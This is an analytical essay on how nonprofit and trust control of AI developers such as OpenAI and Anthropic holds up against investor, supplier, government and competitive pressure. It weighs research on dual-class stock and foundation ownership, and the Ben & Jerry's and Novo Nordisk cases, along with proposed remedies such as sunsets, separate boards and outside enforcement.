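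Suppose a developer owes $50 billion a year for computing under long contracts. It earns $40 billion from customers and raises the other $10 billion from investors. Its board then delays a model for six months over a safety concern, and the developer loses $8 billion in sales. It must now raise $18 billion when it has become a less attractive investment. Investors can put pressure on the board without electing any directors, by refusing to buy shares, paying less for them or asking for a promise that the next model will arrive on time. Even if no investor makes a threat, managers who know the figures will point them out to the board before it decides.

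SoftBank set a condition of this kind in 2025, when its published terms allowed it to cut a planned $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI met the deadline, but the nonprofit kept control of the board. Financial pressure was enough to change the structure, but it did not determine all the terms.

Suppliers of computing power may be harder to replace than investors, because few companies can build data centres on the necessary scale. When OpenAI restructured, it agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft cannot choose any directors, but it could delay extra capacity or favour other customers. Amazon and Google are in a similar position at Anthropic, where they hold non-voting shares and supply computing power.

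Suppliers depend on developers too. A supplier that has built data centres for OpenAI needs OpenAI to pay for them, and would hurt itself by cutting off service. A developer can also spread its work among several suppliers, or negotiate contracts that let it postpone payments during a safety delay. OpenAI's 2019 agreements with its investors are a partial precedent.

The Foundation is less able to support OpenAI Group financially than its wealth suggests, because most of that wealth is stock in the company. If a safety delay frightened investors, the stock would lose value just when the company needed cash.

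### Governments

A government can override a company's decisions without owning any of it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Anthropic's trustees already elected most of its board, but their votes did not affect the order. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government had created a licensing system in practice.

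Governments can push a developer towards caution, as when an official blocks a release, or away from it, as when they want a model for purposes the developer considers unsafe. The US government is also a customer. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed a contract with the Pentagon, hours after President Trump ordered an end to Anthropic's government contracts. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether its Safety and Security Committee reviewed the deal.

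## The arguments for and against lasting control, and the evidence

Supporters of lasting nonprofit control of an AI developer want someone other than investors to have the final say over a dangerous technology. Opponents doubt that anyone should hold that much power if it can't be taken away. Researchers have long studied older companies with unequal voting rights or foundation owners, and have learned a good deal about how such control affects profits but very little about whether it protects a public mission.

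### Investors and the price of caution

The main argument for special voting rights is that investors will press for speed when safety costs money. *Not for Private Gain* made this argument in April 2025, noting that OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit because they expected investors' interests to diverge from humanity's.

Even careful investors can favour a release that puts the public at too much risk. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could add $10 billion to its value by releasing a model early, with a 1% chance that the model does $2 trillion of damage and bankrupts the company. The expected damage is $20 billion, so the public would be better off if the company waited. But investors can lose only the value of their shares, so their expected loss is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. They stand to gain twice that, so they would rationally vote for the release.

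Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, accepts that investors push companies to put profit first but doubts that a clever structure can prevent it. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), he and Lucian Bebchuk argued that directors put share value first because investors elect them and their pay often depends on the share price. This is a reason to let someone other than investors elect directors. However, in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), written after Sam Altman's dismissal and return, Tallarita wrote that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive" when a company needs so much cash.

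Investors are only one source of the pressure. Fried and Reiter cite a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review* that calls employees with shares "superstakeholders", because they may care more about profit than the mission. Competitors also create pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic relaxed its policy of pausing work on a model it considered dangerous, saying it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*. Anthropic's trust already had the right to elect most of the board when the company made this change.

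Fried and Reiter conclude that protecting one or two companies will do society little good, because others will take up whatever profitable projects those companies abandon. This is probably too pessimistic when one company is well ahead of its competitors, since a delay at that company would give everyone more time. But the objection is serious when several companies are close together, as they are now.

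### Guardians who cannot be bought out

A mission clause offers little protection if a buyer can replace the people who interpret it. In May 2025, *Not for Private Gain* therefore called voting control "necessary but not sufficient" and asked for control that nobody could dilute.

The early history of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's shows that special voting rights and a sympathetic law can keep a buyer out only as long as the people in charge want to stay independent, so who holds the votes matters as much as the votes themselves. Its founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, listed the company in 1984 and kept control through dual-class stock. From 1998, Vermont law expressly let a listed company's directors consider the community's interests and decide that independence served them best. But by 1999 the shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the company agreed to a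 takeover by Unilever, a consumer-goods conglomerate.

A nonprofit is a more reliable holder of control in one respect, because nobody inside it can keep the proceeds of a sale. Some companies go further and have no outside investors. At Bosch, the German engineering group, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the equity but has no control, while a separate trust holds 93% of the votes. Patagonia, the clothing company, also divides ownership and control between two mission-driven bodies. Fried and Reiter point out that these companies avoid the conflict between investors and the mission. A leading AI developer could hardly copy them, because it needs outside money to pay for enough computing power.

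### Raising capital without selling control

Developers have raised that money without giving investors control. In 2019 OpenAI warned investors in its for-profit business to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and Microsoft later committed up to $13 billion. Anthropic's listing and the private sale alongside it raised nearly $120 billion, even though Anthropic told buyers of the public shares in its prospectus that they generally could not affect any vote.

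It is harder to tell whether investors pay less for shares because of such control. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, published in June 2026, suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount its stock. The shares traded above the offer price in their first days, but they might have been worth even more with ordinary voting rights. Jesse Fried told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure prevented it from listing at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised if it asked the attorneys general to change their 2025 agreement. If he is right, a nonprofit can raise capital without selling control, but that control becomes open to negotiation if the terms get bad enough.

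A high share price may also mean that investors expect the controlling body to do very little. Neither the OpenAI Foundation nor Anthropic's trust has publicly cancelled a major product against management's wishes. Almost all the evidence that investors will accept such control comes from a period when it has cost them little.

### What happens as controlled companies age

The best-known case against permanent control is *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), by Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, an Israeli law professor. They accept that a talented founder may run a young company better without interference from investors, but argue that this advantage tends to shrink as the founder ages and the business changes, while the drawbacks of the founder's control grow. One of their examples is Sumner Redstone, who still controlled the media company Viacom at 93, while people close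 to him fought in court over his mental competence.

Bebchuk and Kastiel also explain why a controller will not give up special votes that have stopped being useful. Suppose ending them would make a company worth $1 billion more. A founder with 10% of the shares would gain $100 million, and would refuse if control were worth more than that to them. Anthropic's founders, who would together keep roughly 2% of the shares after their pledged donations, would gain only about $20 million, and a trust with no financial stake would gain nothing.

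This last case looks like the worst one for an ordinary company. For a safety mission it also has an advantage, because trustees with no financial stake in the share price lose nothing by delaying a dangerous product.

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, has compiled data on American listings since 1980. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of the companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Over their first three years, dual-class technology companies beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4 points.

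Ritter's comparison is evidence against the view that investors always do badly without equal votes, but it does not show that unequal votes caused the higher returns. Founders of the most promising companies can insist on shares with extra votes because investors are eager to buy in, so companies with unequal votes may have been stronger to begin with. Three years is also too short to test an argument about ageing founders.

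Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste (2018) studied a longer period in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*. They matched American dual-class companies with similar single-class ones and compared their market values relative to assets as the companies aged. The dual-class companies were more valuable on average at first, but the premium had disappeared about six to nine years after listing. The gap between the controllers' votes and their share of the equity also tended to widen, which fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's explanation. If Anthropic followed the average, any premium would disappear between 2032 and 2035.

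The two sets of results are compatible, because a company can do well for three years and lose its advantage by the eighth. But both measure value to investors. A company's valuation could fall because the people in control have become lazy or self-interested, or because they are spending profits on the mission as they promised, and share prices alone don't show which. The studies are a fair guide to what lasting control might cost investors, and they give reason to worry about any controller who stays for decades, but they do not measure safety.

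### Boards that choose themselves

Special voting rights protect whoever holds them, whether or not they do the job well. This protection is most worrying when the people in control also choose their successors, as the directors of OpenAI's Foundation and the trustees of Anthropic's trust do. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called Anthropic's reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

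Most critics expect the people in charge to be too weak. The tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that because many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Fried and Reiter argue that these "self-appointed mission guardians" may also do too much, because nobody can replace them or design a bonus for benefiting humanity. They might then harm both investors and their own mission.

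Fried and Reiter doubt that this will happen at OpenAI in the short run, because its directors are new, competitors have caught up, and engineers could take a cancelled project elsewhere. They expect the danger to grow as later directors, whom nobody can foresee, take over. Supporters reply that boards elected by investors can fail too, and that a board chosen for its commitment to safety at least starts with the right aim. But the objection is mostly about later directors, whom that reply doesn't address.

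### Ben & Jerry's after 2000

Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company, it signed an agreement meant to preserve the company's social mission. Nine of the 11 seats on the subsidiary's board went to independent directors who elected one another. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the brand's integrity, and could block trademark uses that it reasonably thought inconsistent with the brand. Unilever owned all the stock, appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

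Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board kept their disputes private for about twenty years. The board says its objections saved a Vermont factory from closure in 2008. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the West Bank and East Jerusalem, and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. The board had wanted this despite Unilever's objections. The chief executive, whom Unilever had chosen, added a sentence promising to stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the board publicly disowned that sentence.

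Unilever faced lawsuits, criticism from politicians and a boycott of its products, and at least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities. In June 2022 it settled with the licensee, Avi Zinger, by giving him the permanent right to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names in Israel and the disputed areas. The board sued Unilever, then settled in return for promises of $5 million for human rights groups and regular purchases from Palestinian almond farmers. In 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had broken that settlement.

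Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum changed the bylaws of its subsidiary Ben & Jerry's to add a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees on the board. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

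Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors harmed investors and ended up with permanent sales in the places they had wanted to leave. They also argue that the directors went beyond the company's historical mission, which its charter described as nonpartisan. The directors said they were protecting the mission and the brand. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes.

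The cost to Unilever is hard to measure. Its market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results in the same period. The damage to the mission is clearer, though it is not evidence that guardians should have had less power. The directors could start a dispute with Unilever but could not replace the chief executive, stop the deal with Zinger or prevent the spin-off. Control stock would probably have let them do all three, but it might have cost investors even more.

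The case therefore supports both the investors' objection to unaccountable guardians and the claim that contract rights are a weak way to protect a mission. Fried and Reiter find that only two other companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have a sharp conflict between guardians and investors built into their structure. They count the 2023 dismissal of Altman as a second failure and note that Anthropic has so far avoided one. Three companies are too few to estimate how often such an arrangement fails.

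### Foundation-owned companies and Novo Nordisk

Foundations have controlled companies in northern Europe for much longer. Denmark has many examples, including the brewer Carlsberg. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and three colleagues, compared Danish foundation-owned companies with other companies. The foundations rarely sold their companies, which borrowed less and replaced their managers less often than the others. Thomsen estimates that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive at least 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies.

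A founder is more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already large and successful, so some of this difference probably existed before the foundation took over. Low turnover among managers could mean either patience or a reluctance to dismiss anyone. But stability doesn't seem to worsen the companies' results. In an earlier study, Thomsen and Caspar Rose (2004) found that listed Danish companies with foundation owners performed no worse than others.

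These findings weaken the claim that a self-selecting board will inevitably ruin a business. They are less useful for judging boards with a safety mission, because most of these foundations want their companies to make money. The largest example is the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Its foundation's purposes are to give the business a stable basis and to support medical research, hospitals and other good causes. Fried and Reiter point out that the foundation needs a steady flow of cash from the company for most of these purposes.

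In 2025 the foundation showed how quickly it could use its power. It held about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares but 77% of the votes. The company had lost ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and its share price had fallen by more than half since mid-2024. The foundation wanted to replace much of the board at once, while the directors preferred a more gradual change. On 21 October the chair, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors said they would leave. On 14 November shareholders elected the foundation's candidates, including its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who became chair of the company.

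The other stockholders owned 72% of the shares but had only 23% of the votes, so they could not have stopped the change even if they had all opposed it. The process took less than four weeks. The directors of Ben & Jerry's had fought Unilever for more than four years and lost their seats.

The comparison strongly supports control stock over contract rights, but the two bodies also had different aims. Novo Nordisk's foundation intervened because the company was falling behind commercially, which could benefit investors and employees with shares. A foundation that replaced a board for moving too fast would ask those same groups to accept a loss. OpenAI's nonprofit directors had enough votes in 2023 but still gave way when the staff threatened to leave.

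Sørensen's two positions also created a new problem. A foundation whose chair leads the company has excellent information about it, but may find it harder to judge the company's next mistake because the chair may have helped make it.

### Investors without a voice

Large institutional investors have opposed dual-class stock for years because it makes them bear losses they cannot vote to prevent. Defenders usually reply that these investors knew the terms and could have paid less or bought something else. That reply is stronger for OpenAI's early investors, whom the company had warned in writing, than for someone whose pension fund tracks a stock-market index and has to buy whatever the index includes.

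Anthropic once let a large majority of its investors overrule the trust. Fried and Reiter called this power a "kill switch" and thought investors would use it only against unreasonable trustees, because investors were unlikely to oppose safety measures when humanity was really at risk. That may be too optimistic, since the most likely dispute would be over whether the risk was real. When Anthropic went public, outside investors lost this power, which was the main protection that had made Fried and Reiter less worried about Anthropic than about OpenAI.

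### The better steward

A permanent controller can also shut out someone who would do the job better. In an ordinary company, the threat of a takeover gives managers a reason to perform well. OpenAI accepts in its charter that another developer might deserve to take the lead, and promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first and to help it instead. In May 2025 Not for Private Gain could not establish whether this promise would survive the restructuring.

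Special voting rights let a controlling nonprofit refuse to sell to a better steward, but they don't prevent it from selling to one. The objection to them is therefore strongest if the nonprofit's board is a bad steward and doesn't know it. Even then, an open takeover market would be a poor way to correct the mistake, because it favours the buyer who expects the most profit. If a careful bidder thinks a developer is worth $500 billion and a careless one expects to make it worth $600 billion by cutting tests, the careless bidder can offer more. Price is a useful test of buyers for a supermarket chain, but not for a company whose products might harm people who own no shares.

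### Power in a few hands

Both sides object to a small group controlling a very consequential technology, but they have different groups in mind. *Not for Private Gain* quotes Altman as saying in 2020 that it would be "for sure not okay" for one group of investors to capture the value AGI might create. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, instead criticises the company. It examines the document in which Anthropic sets out the values of its Claude models, and objects that a team in San Francisco decided those values for users in dozens of countries. It also argues that a thorough private document can make questions seem settled when the public should still be debating them.

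The same criticism applies to special stock, because four trustees currently choose a majority of Anthropic's directors and 11 people on the Foundation's board choose all of OpenAI Group's. But cancelling the special stock would give that choice to the largest ordinary shareholders, not to the public. At OpenAI, those would be Microsoft, the Foundation and a few large funds. The criticism is a convincing argument for public oversight, but it gives little reason to prefer investors to trustees.

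### The proposed remedies

Four remedies come up most often. The table shows which objection each one mainly meets and who could adopt it at OpenAI.

| Remedy | Objection it mainly meets | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| A sunset on the special stock | Poor guardians can stay for ever and shut out better ones | OpenAI Group's board and stockholders, with the Foundation's approval |
| Separate boards | Guardians end up judging their own decisions | The Foundation's board alone |
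| Published voting rules | Investors cannot tell what they are buying | OpenAI, or the securities regulator when the company lists |
| Outside enforcement | Guardians answer to nobody | The attorneys general by agreement, or a legislature |

Bebchuk and Kastiel propose a sunset, under which special voting rights would expire after a fixed period, such as 10 or 15 years, unless stockholders with no link to the controller voted to extend them. This suits a company controlled by a founder whose talents may fade. At a company with a safety mission, it would let investors decide whether the rights continue, though the special stock is meant to keep investors from taking control, and possibly just as the technology became most dangerous. Morley and colleagues, by contrast, designed Anthropic's trust to make the trustees harder to overrule over time, because of the "increasing need for commitment"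 as the technology becomes more powerful.

A compromise would leave the stock in place but limit the terms of the Foundation's directors. Under a nine-year limit, for example, a poor director would eventually have to leave, and the nonprofit would keep control. The limit would have to come from the nonprofit's own rules. Magnum used a nine-year limit to remove directors it disagreed with, which shows that an owner can use term limits against a board. Even with term limits, directors could still choose successors who think exactly as they do.

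There is some evidence for separate boards. Henry Hansmann, a Yale law professor, and Thomsen studied 113 Danish foundation-owned companies in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013). They measured how separate each foundation was from its company, for example whether the two boards had different members. Companies whose foundations were more separate tended to perform better financially. Hansmann and Thomsen attributed this to a separate board looking at the company more as an outside owner would.

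That result is about profit, but the same reasoning applies to safety, because a director who did not approve a release can more easily admit that it was a mistake. Anthropic's trustees already do not sit on the company's board. At OpenAI, where most directors sit on both boards, separating the boards would be the simplest of the four changes. A fully separate Foundation board would need its own staff and a firm right to information to know what the company was doing.

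Publishing the voting rules takes little effort and would help investors most. When Anthropic was private, Fried and Reiter could not find out which board decisions needed more than the trust's four votes, because the agreement listing them was confidential. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to disclose so little. Investors who know the rules can pay a price that reflects them, and outsiders can check whether guardians have used their powers, although publication gives nobody a new right to object.

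The letter Not for Private Gain asked for outside enforcement, either through stronger powers for OpenAI's nonprofit, which the attorneys general could then oversee, or through a separate enforcement system written into the company's certificate. It did not say who should run that system. Letting all of humanity sue as beneficiaries would be difficult, because the company could face thousands of contradictory claims. A workable version might name a few independent organisations and let them sue only over serious breaches.

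Regulators are the more familiar choice. In Denmark, a government agency supervises foundations that own businesses and can remove their directors. American attorneys general have broad powers over charities, but Tallarita, cited by Fried and Reiter, has argued that they are too busy and understaffed to police charities properly. Attorneys general are also elected or appointed politicians with their own priorities, as the Hershey case showed. They have even less authority over Anthropic's trust because it is not a charity.

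All four remedies would improve how one company governs itself but would not bind its competitors. Tallarita therefore regards good corporate governance as useful for a transitional period. He wrote, in a passage quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), that it "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". A law requiring every developer to meet the same safety standard would remove much of the commercial disadvantage of caution, at least in the countries that enforced it. It would also make the choice of guardians less important, because a company could no longer release a prohibited model, no matter who elected its board.
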